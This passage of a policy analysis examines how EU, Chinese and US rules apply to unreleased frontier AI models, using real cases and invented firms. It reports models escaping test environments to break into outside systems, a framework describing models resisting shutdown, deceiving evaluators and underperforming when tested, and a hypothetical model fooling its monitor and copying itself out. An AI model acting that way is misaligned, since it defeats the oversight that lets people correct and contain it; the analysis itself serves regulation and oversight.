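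### The AI Office's powers and how it has used them

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum in California is $1 million per violation.

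The AI Office's power to evaluate models under Article 92 is the closest thing in EU law to the testing that CAISI and UK AISI do by agreement. The Office can use it when a developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model, including its source code if necessary, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a power to evaluate models before release. That may be right for a model that its developer plans to place on the market, but it is much less certain for one that will never be placed there.

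Staffing also limits what the AI Office can do. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

So far, the AI Office is known to have used its powers only to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent the first requests on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, and that it has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could matter a great deal for unreleased models, which few people outside a company know about.

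The AI Office then turned to incidents in which models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that the office had begun enforcement but did not name the companies.

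OpenAI had also failed to report an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares writes that the Act required a report and that Brussels has admitted it never received one. The Commission had no power to fine OpenAI for this at the time. The episode still suggests that the Commission thinks the Act covers models during testing, because otherwise OpenAI would not have owed a report.

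Lawyers whom Constantin cites dispute that, arguing that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing. He describes the Act as product legislation, and these models had not formally become products.

A recall would do little in such a case. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a company can say it has shut the model down and is using another. He suggests that regulators might instead restrict a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem. That would suit an unreleased model better, if the Act applies to such models.

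### The case for covering internal use

Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has made the most detailed argument that it does. He finds four grounds for this in Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope, and all four concern AI systems.

The most direct way to bring an unreleased system under EU law is through "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's "own use in the Union". An American developer that gives staff in its Paris office an internal coding assistant would meet this definition. The article applies wherever the developer is based and makes no exception for internal systems.

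Pistillo also argues that a company might place a system on the market by using it in its own business. The definition requires a commercial activity but no sale, and another EU regulation defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. He concedes that this reading stretches the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and would leave little difference between the two terms. He cites the Commission's guidelines, which list use "for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market, but omits the rest of the example, which limits it to processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights.

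The Act can also apply to a company's internal systems because it covers "deployers" in the EU, and it defines a deployer as someone using an AI system under their authority. The American state laws define the word more narrowly, so a company that uses its own system internally can count as deploying it under the Act but not under those laws.

The remaining route covers companies outside the EU whose system's output is "used in the Union". Pistillo gives the example of a developer that automates its research abroad and passes the results to staff in Europe, who use them in their work.

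These routes would achieve little by themselves, because the Act places no special duties on most AI systems and does not list coding assistants as a high-risk use. The duties to notify, evaluate and report apply to models, so Pistillo also has to link the system to the model inside it.

He finds it in the AI Act's Recital 97, one of the law's introductory explanatory paragraphs. When a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". An internal model nearly always works as part of a system, because it needs tools and permissions to be useful. On this argument, a frontier model would come under the Act as soon as staff in Europe began using it for real work.

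Pistillo also argues that covering internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them would be at odds with the Act's purpose, because the Act would then apply to a company's weaker, specialised tools but not to the models that pose the greatest risk.

### The case against

Article 2(1)(a) refers to companies putting *systems* into service, but for *models* it mentions only placing on the market. The drafters used both terms in the same sentence, so the omission is unlikely to be an accident. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

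Recital 97 also causes problems for Pistillo's argument. The passage he relies on is immediately followed by an exclusion, under which the duties for models should "in any case not apply" to a developer's own model if the developer uses it only internally, in processes that are inessential to providing others with products or services, and if this does not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exclusion in a footnote but does not answer it. He can hardly rely on the recital to treat internal use as placing on the market and then ignore the exclusion that limits that reading.

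The next sentence supports his argument, however. It says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the harm they could do. This could mean that the exclusion for internal processes covers only less capable models. Or "relevant obligations" could mean whatever duties already apply, in which case the sentence adds nothing for internal use. The Commission's guidelines state the exclusion without an exception for models with systemic risk, which slightly favours the second reading. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

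The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company builds and puts into service only for "scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly, because elsewhere the Act contrasts scientific research with research aimed at a product. To tell the two apart, he borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. The AI equivalent might be a small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception.

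The comparison with chemicals has limits because, as Pistillo admits, some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. EU data protection law also interprets scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. A developer could use that definition to argue that making better AI is itself science. But it would still have to show that science was the model's sole purpose, which is difficult for a company that sells AI.

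Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo argues that internal deployment ends this exemption, since using a system for real work puts it into service. But the exemption might never end for a model considered separately from any system, because the Act has no concept of putting a model into service.

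The argument over the summer's incidents centres on the same article. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real systems. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and an agent that escapes from a simulated environment does not clearly fit that definition.

### A model that only builds the next model

Suppose Marrable has an internal model called Alder, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. Marrable uses Alder only to write code and run experiments for Birch, a separate model it plans to sell in Europe. Some of the engineers who work with Alder are in Dublin.

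On Pistillo's reading, Marrable puts a system into service when the Dublin engineers start using Alder through a coding tool, and Alder then counts as placed on the market under Recital 97. Neither research exemption applies, because Marrable is developing a product and has gone beyond testing the tool. The exclusion for internal processes doesn't apply either if Alder is essential to Birch. Marrable would have to notify the Commission about Alder, assess its risks and, as a signatory of the Code, submit a report on it.

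On the market-only reading, the duties for models never begin, because Marrable has supplied Alder to nobody. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for development, and Alder is one. Marrable could switch Alder off the day after Birch's launch without affecting Birch's customers. Alder would then be inessential to *providing* Birch, however useful it was in *creating* it.

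The market-only reading seems to fit the wording better, because the articles support it directly, while Pistillo's reading depends on a recital and a generous interpretation of "providing". His reading fits the purpose of the law better, and it becomes more persuasive as companies use models for more of their development work. If Alder wrote nearly all of Birch's code, Marrable would find it awkward to argue in court that Alder was not essential to its product.

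Location also matters, because Marrable would not be using the system in the EU if it let only its California staff use Alder. If the Dublin office received code that Alder had written, the Act would still cover the system because of its output. But Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market only when its system is placed on the market or put into service, and sending code to Dublin probably would not count as either.

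Other internal uses are easier to classify under the guidelines:

| Marrable's use of an unreleased model | Does the model count as placed on the market? |
|---|---|
| Checking European customers' conversations with a public model for danger | Probably yes, if the service can't run safely without it |
| Ranking applicants for jobs in the Dublin office | Yes, because it affects people's rights |
| Writing code for the next commercial model | Disputed |
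| Summarising internal meetings | Probably not |
| Serving as a deliberately flawed test subject in a deception study | No, if that is its sole purpose |

The conversation checker shows that a model can fall under the Act even if no customer uses it directly. OpenAI has internal models that do similar work, which it described in its account of UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards.

### What the Commission has said since

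The guidelines are the Commission's fullest statement on internal use. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its *General FAQ* repeats that using a model for essential internal processes counts as placing it on the market. Neither text states whether building the next model is an essential process.

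In September 2026, after the incidents, the Commission went further by telling Soares that the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", so they cover a model still in development. A few days earlier, its spokesman Thomas Regnier had said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU.

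The September statement conflicts with both Pistillo's view and the market-only reading. Apollo Research's summary of his memorandum, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), lists pre-training among the activities that fall outside the Act. Under Recital 97, the duties for models likewise start only when a model goes on the market. The Commission's position is easiest to defend for a model that eventually goes on the market. Its developer would then have to show that it had managed the risks from the beginning, including during months when nobody outside the company could use the model.

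The Commission's broad definition of a single model may matter more in practice. Under the guidelines, everything a developer makes from the same main training run is one model, whether made before or after launch. If Marrable had made Birch by training Alder further, the two would be one model, and Birch's launch would bring Alder's internal use under the Act. An unreleased version without safeguards would be covered for the same reason if the public version were on sale in the EU. OpenAI's missing report on the RubyGems incident would be easy to explain if the models involved were versions of ones it already sold in the EU.

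The harder cases are therefore internal models with their own training run, such as the original Alder. When the Commission describes duties before release, it assumes a launch is coming. In its guidelines, it expects notification from companies training a model "with a view to" placing it on the market, and its FAQ refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". Neither description fits Alder, though both fit Birch from the day Marrable plans it.

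A company's obligations therefore depend a good deal on its intentions, which can change. If Marrable cancelled Birch's launch in August, it would already have notified the Commission and spent months assessing risks, but there would be no launch to finish the model report for. If it instead decided to sell Alder, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, even though its engineers might have been using the model for a year. A company that wanted to avoid early scrutiny could delay deciding whether to release a model.

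The AI Office could still learn about Alder through Birch. The Code's model report describes how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. If Marrable planned to use Alder to improve Birch, it would have to say so in Birch's report, and the office could then ask further questions.

Larkfield sells nothing, so it has no such report to file. The AI Office's powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines apply to "providers", and the Act defines a model's provider as a company that develops the model and places it on the market. If the market-only reading is correct, Larkfield is not a provider, and the office could not even require it to say whether it has a frontier model.

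## "Services to the public" in China's rules

China's rules on generative AI exclude internal use more plainly than EU law does. The exclusion is in the second article of the rules and has no exceptions, while the EU's exclusion of purely internal processes is in an explanatory recital and does have exceptions. A company that offers no service to the public in mainland China does not have to test or file anything under these rules, however capable its model is.

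The rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023). They took effect on 15 August that year.

### The scope clause

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, translation in AGORA) covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, research institutions and other bodies that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" but do not offer the public there a service based on it.

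Because the clause exempts use as well as research and development, a whole company can rely on a model without coming under the Measures. If it exempted only research and development, officials could argue that a company no longer qualified once its staff relied on the model for everyday work. The clause also sets no limit on computing power or capability.

The regulators narrowed the scope on purpose. Their April 2023 draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the Chinese public. The accounting firm PwC explains in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) that the final text dropped "develops". The final text also covers only those who serve the public directly, whereas the draft included indirect providers.

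### Who must file

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing only from public services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase broadly covers services that could influence what large numbers of people think or do, though the Measures do not define it. A general chatbot open to everyone is a clear example.

A provider with its own model completes a national filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company whose app calls a model already filed nationally completes a lighter local registration. Both processes start at the company's local cyberspace office. Live apps must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November.

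This is formally a filing rather than a licence, but in practice it is probably closer to permission. Article 17 does not explicitly require CAC approval or filing before launch, and Article 23 covers permits separately. However, the CAC's term for the number that a registered app receives translates as "launch number", which suggests that the CAC expects companies to finish the process before launching. Officials can also order a provider that seriously breaks the Measures to suspend its service.

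The Measures set no time limit for the review, and the CAC's notice gives no processing times. A developer planning a launch therefore has no equivalent of the 30-day maximum in the American executive order.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and 955 apps or functions had completed local registration. The regulatory news service MLex put the national total at 748 at the end of 2025, in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so 497 services completed filing in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. These figures include only successful filings, so they do not show how many companies failed or gave up.

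In September and October alone, 133 services completed national filing, whereas CAISI's total as of May was just over 40 evaluations. Chinese officials could hardly examine 133 services in two months as closely as CAISI or UK AISI examines a frontier model, and the system relies heavily on tests that developers run themselves.

### What the developer tests

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what to test. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped draft it, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a full translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

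The developer first samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting the data, it samples again, then filters all of it before training. In the assessment, 96% of items must be acceptable in a manual check of at least 4,000, and 98% in an automated check of at least a tenth of the data.

The developer then tests the model's answers:

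| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of the listed risks in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

With the smallest samples, a model can give 100 risky answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It must also refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer. The last test stops a developer from passing by making its model avoid every sensitive subject. The questions in that test must cover topics such as China's history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

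The 2,000-question bank must cover 31 risks. The developer needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks concerning political and social values or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130 questions, and the developer decides how to distribute the remaining 870. The developer must update the bank at least once a month and repeat its safety assessment after any important update to the model.

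The developer writes the questions and marks the answers, so easy questions make a pass more likely. The standard is also less binding than its precise numbers suggest. Chinesestandard.net's *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), a catalogue entry, classes it as recommended. The 90% pass mark is in the main text, but the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix labelled "for reference". A company could in principle test its model differently, but that would be risky because the standard is meant to support the filing process and guide the officials who oversee it.

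### What officials check

Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections by explaining where their training data came from, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work, and by giving officials technical help and data. This could support a thorough examination, but neither the Measures nor the standard requires officials to run their own tests before accepting a filing, or developers to hand over their models' weights.

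CSET's translators question how far officials can enforce the standard's stricter requirements, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. The CAC does police products already on the market. In July 2026 it reported that the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). But this is little evidence about models that companies keep to themselves.

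### Content and dangerous capabilities

The tests mainly check whether a model's answers are lawful and acceptable to the state. The standard groups its 31 risks under violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial wrongs, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The first group includes subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harm to the national image.

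The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape human control. A developer could include questions about weapons under terrorism or national security, but a model would pass if it refused to answer them. Two models that refuse to attack a computer network get the same result, even if only one is capable of it. UK AISI avoided this problem by testing GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off.

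The standard requires developers to check their models regularly for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and to separate the computers that train a model from those that run it. These security measures protect the model from attackers but do not test what it can do.

Chinese officials are aware of the other dangers. In September 2026, TC260, the committee responsible for the testing standard, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* under the CAC's guidance. The framework describes models that resist shutdown, deceive evaluators and break out of test environments into real systems. It also warns that AI could improve itself faster than people can foresee or control. It reports that some models deliberately perform worse when they detect a test, which would be a problem for any test that uses a question bank.

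The framework includes guidelines for research and development, so its advice is relevant to models that nobody outside the company uses. But it is guidance meant to build consensus and does not extend the filing duty to those models.

### Internal, business-only and foreign use

Suppose that the hypothetical companies Larkfield and Marrable were based in Shanghai. The scope clause would apply to them as follows:

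| Use of the model | Do the Interim Measures apply? |
|---|---|
| Larkfield uses it only for its own research | No |
| Marrable sells it to a bank, which uses it only on internal files | Probably not |
| Marrable sells it to a retailer, which puts it in a chatbot for shoppers | Yes for the retailer, arguably for Marrable |
| Marrable offers it only to users in Singapore | No |
| A foreign company offers its model to the mainland public | Yes |

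The Measures do not require an assessment from Larkfield, even if its model is the most capable in the country. China's data protection and cybersecurity laws still apply to Larkfield.

Sales to businesses are harder to classify because the Measures do not define "the public". On PwC's reading, the Measures do not cover Marrable if it reaches the public only indirectly. However, Article 22 defines providers to include companies that offer services through a programmable interface, which is how Marrable would normally supply both the bank and the retailer. The CAC could argue that Marrable became a provider once shoppers were using its model. The retailer would probably push Marrable to file anyway, because the retailer can use the lighter local registration only if the model has already completed national filing.

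The Measures' scope clause is limited to the mainland, so they don't cover a Chinese company that serves only foreign users or a service offered only in Hong Kong. A company with foreign users may still have duties where those users are, for example under the EU's AI Act. If a foreign service reaches the mainland public and breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the CAC to have other agencies take "technical measures", which presumably means blocking it. Foreign companies can also file. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that Apple's AI service had completed filing for tablets and laptops.

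The Measures do not mention publishing a model's weights. A developer that only posts weights for download could argue that it generates no content for anyone and so provides no service. If that argument is right, the developer could make its model available worldwide without filing it in China, but anyone who used the weights to run a public chatbot would have to file.

If Larkfield decided in 2027 to open its research model to the public, it would have to file. Under the standard, an assessor looks for records showing that the developer sampled each data source before collecting from it. Larkfield could not honestly create those records afterward, so it might have to retrain the model or persuade officials to accept other evidence. A Chinese developer that might later release a model therefore has a practical reason, though no legal duty, to follow parts of the standard from the start.

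### The plans announced in November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards and ethical rules covering the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Caixin notes that China still has no national law devoted to AI. Officials have made similar statements before. The justice minister spoke of faster work on AI legislation at the annual parliamentary session in the spring, and TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported that the planning agency promised on 31 July to speed up an AI law.

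The Phoenix AI Research Institute's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), from a Chinese news site, adds that companies would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they could test new products under supervision. The institute expects the rules to cover models from development through deployment.

That would not necessarily cover unreleased models. The existing standard already covers early stages such as data collection and training, but it applies only to companies that provide services to the public. A new standard could cover a model's whole life and still exclude Larkfield. The outcome depends on whether the new law keeps the exemption in Article 2, which is not yet known because Wang announced plans but no draft.

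Standards may arrive before the law. By August 2026 China had written nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), and the industry ministry was organising AI ethics reviews in several cities. A company with no public service to file would have little reason to follow a life-cycle standard that was only recommended, as the current one is.

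The proposal most likely to affect unreleased models would, according to Phoenix, require developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Phoenix presents the plans as timely after this year's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. A disclosure duty limited to public services could miss such incidents. If the duty applied to all developers, Larkfield would have to report such an incident even though it had never offered its model to anyone.

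## Models kept from the public: five cases

Larkfield and Marrable are invented, but real models have also done important work without being released to the public. In 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. OpenAI used an internal model to disprove a well-known mathematical conjecture, and Anthropic used unreleased models to find a new attack on a type of encryption. The company Safe Superintelligence planned to release nothing until it had reached its final goal. Little is public about some of these cases, so the fifth case is invented to include the dates that the real ones lack.

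### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 as a "gated research preview". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They used the model to look for weaknesses in their own code. The first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations.

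Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $125 per million of output, although it set aside up to $100 million in credits for users. Partners could use the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These are commercial terms, so it is hard to argue that the partners were mainly evaluating the model and that California's definition of deployment therefore did not apply.

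Anthropic's staff were using the model widely before its development was finished, and Charnock and colleagues cite a company figure that it made staff four times as productive on average. If California's law covers the model, the law's duties for internal use applied first, and the transparency report was due by the day in April when the first partner got access. Anthropic published a system card, which describes a model's abilities and the tests it went through, and this card probably served as the report.

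The law may not cover Mythos Preview. Anthropic has not published how much computing power it used to build the model, and Jared Kaplan has said that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. If Mythos Preview was one of them, Anthropic did not owe California the report or any account of internal use, even though it considered the model too dangerous to release to the public.

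The record of which officials saw the model, and when, is incomplete. Anthropic mentions "several weeks of close collaboration" with the US government and others before the June expansion, but names no agency. The *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory*, an index on Gwern.net, lists a 2026 article by Curi and Sabin titled "NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos despite Blacklist". A headline is weak evidence, but if it is right, the NSA was using a Mythos model in the same year that its director got the job of deciding which models count as covered. UK AISI probably tested Mythos Preview before the partners received it, since Anthropic reportedly did not leave the institute out of pre-release testing until September.

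President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic announced the 150 new organisations, so the 30-day window did not exist when the first partners got the model. If it had existed, it would have opened in early March, counting back from the date those partners got access, but it would never have opened if counted back from a public release, because there was none.

If any of the roughly 200 partner organisations received the model in the EU, Anthropic placed it on the EU market at that point and took on duties under EU law. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring those duties.

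Anthropic also used Mythos Preview for research, and in July it described two attacks the model had found mostly on its own: one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. Neither affects systems in use. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the company showed the work to the US government and industry partners before publishing it. No testing regime required Anthropic to do this, and it did much the same in November with a model that had no outside users.

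### The OpenAI model behind the December papers

In six papers dated 4 December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers construct spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere under continuous maps but not under smooth ones. A proof in the Lean checking language confirms that at least one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), OpenAI attributes the papers to an unnamed internal model.

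Very little else about the model is public. It was running before 4 December, and OpenAI's researchers had access to it. It is not known how long they had used it, how many other staff had access, or whether CAISI or UK AISI ever tested it.

The model may not stay internal, judging by an earlier case. In August, Harvey (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* that an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, had produced ten results on long-standing problems. GPT-6 Astra was public by the time UK AISI described its tests on 1 December. The December model could likewise be an early version of a product, or it could be a research system that OpenAI will never sell.

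OpenAI owed California no transparency report when it published the papers, because publishing them did not deploy the model. Anyone can read the proofs, which are the model's output, without getting access to the model. Giving a university mathematician an account to try further problems could count as deployment, unless the main purpose was to evaluate the model.

The duties for internal use are less certain. OpenAI must include the model in a quarterly summary to California if training it took more than 10^26 operations and if proving theorems counts as using it. OpenAI could argue that it was still testing what the model could do, and the law doesn't rule out that argument. A company can therefore get a major scientific result from a model while describing the work as a test.

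European mathematicians will use the model's output, but that alone would not trigger the EU's duties for models. OpenAI might also claim the exemption for scientific research. Pure mathematics is about as strong a basis for that claim as a company could have, but the claim would fail if the model also helped write OpenAI's software. More importantly, the Commission would consider the model already covered if it came from the same main training run as a product on sale in Europe. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did.

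### The Claude models behind the lattice papers

Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points. Two of the US government's standards for resisting future quantum computers depend on it. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on the subject. The most prominent describes a new quantum attack, which does not currently threaten the two standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks, and that even those are far from practical. The attack's importance is theoretical. It means that scaling up the standards in a certain way would add less protection against quantum computers than researchers had believed.

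Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models for this research, as part of its effort to learn what its systems can do. The company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, so officials had the results two weeks before the public did. CIRG says its members received the drafts on the same date.

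The officials received a set of mathematical results, and nothing published shows that they also received the models. Anthropic has given government testers much more in other cases. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving them versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. With that kind of access, the officials could have looked for attacks that Anthropic had not thought to try, instead of only reading a draft and checking the attacks Anthropic had found.

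Officials also learned of a second set of discoveries, which the press at first confused with the lattice papers. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote that day that it was unclear whether the announcement referred to Anthropic's published work. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) explained that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected systems. The statement doesn't identify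 the models either, so it is unknown whether they are the ones behind the lattice papers or OpenAI's mathematics.

The government acted on what it heard. Matishak and Martin reported that the NSA pressed those who run secret government and military systems to switch to quantum-resistant encryption sooner. This is the best evidence so far that officials can get something useful from an unreleased model without a law requiring it.

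No law on frontier models would have produced the same result as quickly. Finding a weakness in encryption isn't a critical safety incident under California law, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. Anthropic's confidential summary to the state might have covered the risk, but it could have arrived up to three months later and left out the assessment's findings. Executive Order 14409 is more relevant because it is about cyber capabilities, but it is voluntary.

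Still, the companies decided what to disclose. They write that they "promptly reported" the weaknesses, but in the same statement they decline to publish exactly when they found them, so outsiders can't tell whether "promptly" meant two days or two months. There may be good security reasons for withholding the dates, but the public has to rely on the companies and on officials who have also said little.

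The companies added that they were strengthening the safeguards on both their internal and commercial models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on common cryptography. The change to internal models is notable because staff may otherwise work with helpful-only versions.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They announced that the company would have "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. It would sell nothing until it had built one, so that commercial pressure would not distract it. Investors had reportedly put in about $3 billion by the spring of 2025.

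Sutskever has since sounded less committed to this plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw merit in going straight to superintelligence but said SSI might not, because building it could take a long time and because there is value in letting the world see powerful AI at work. He said that even under the original plan, the company would release its system gradually. SSI had no product at the time, and its plans may have changed again since.

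Only people at SSI are known to have used its models. SSI has not published what the models can do or how much computing power they took, and there is no public record of a government test. SSI was not among the five developers that NIST had named by May 2026 as having agreements with CAISI.

SSI is the real company most similar to Larkfield. Like Larkfield, it almost certainly has too little revenue to count as a large developer in California or New York, so the most either state could require from it before a release is an incident report.

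Under a gradual release, the duties would start at different times. Suppose SSI gives its first paying customer access on 1 March 2027 and earns $600 million by the end of that year. Its basic transparency report would be due by 1 March. The duties of a large developer, which include publishing a plan for managing the risks, would start only on 1 January 2028, because they depend on revenue in the previous calendar year. SSI could sell its model for ten months before it had to publish that plan, even if the model were the most capable in the world.

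Export controls could affect SSI more than any other regime before it releases a model. The company has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and no current rule is known to require a licence for sending a model's weights between them. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June would change that immediately. Anthropic lost its customers for a time. SSI has no customers, but part of its research staff would lose access to the model.

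In the EU, whether SSI must notify the Commission about a model depends largely on how definite a company's plan to sell a model has to be before the duty applies. SSI intends to release a model eventually, but it may not know which one or where it will offer it.

### An internal model that builds its successor

Suppose Marrable trains a model called Cedar with 2 × 10^26 operations and finishes in December 2026. From 1 January 2027, 2,000 of its staff use Cedar to build a successor, Damson. Most of them work in California, with some in New York and Dublin. On 15 March, Marrable settles its plans for Damson's training run, which is separate from Cedar's and uses 4 × 10^26 operations. On 1 October, it releases Damson to the public in the United States and the EU and retires Cedar, which no one outside the company has ever used.

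Marrable has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and it already has a published safety framework in California. It sends its summaries every three months, at the start of each quarter. Its dated duties in 2027 are as follows:

| Date | What Marrable owes | Under |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 January | A review of Cedar's risks and safeguards, as part of the decision to use it so widely | California |
| By 1 January | Registration and a published safety framework | New York |
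| By 1 January | A model report on Cedar, if the AI Act covers it | EU Code |
| By 15 January at the latest | Notification of Cedar, if the AI Act covers it | EU |
| By 29 March | Notification of Damson | EU |
| 1 April, 1 July and 1 October | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | California and New York |
| By 1 October | A transparency report on Damson | California and New York |
| By 1 October | Evaluations of Damson and a model report on it | EU Code |

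The two conditional entries for Cedar apply only under Pistillo's reading of the Act. If Marrable had made Damson by training Cedar further, the Commission would regard them as one model, and Marrable would have had to notify the Commission in 2026, when Marrable planned the original run.

An incident would add reporting deadlines. Suppose Marrable discovers on 10 May that Cedar has deceived its monitoring software and copied itself to an outside server, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Marrable must tell New York by 13 May and California by 25 May. If the AI Act covers Cedar, Marrable must also tell the AI Office by 15 May. An imminent risk of death or serious injury would shorten both states' deadlines to 24 hours.

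Marrable could offer Cedar to CAISI at any time, but the 30-day window applies only to Damson. If officials count back from the public launch, the window opens on 1 September, when Cedar would have been in use for eight months and Damson would be nearly finished.

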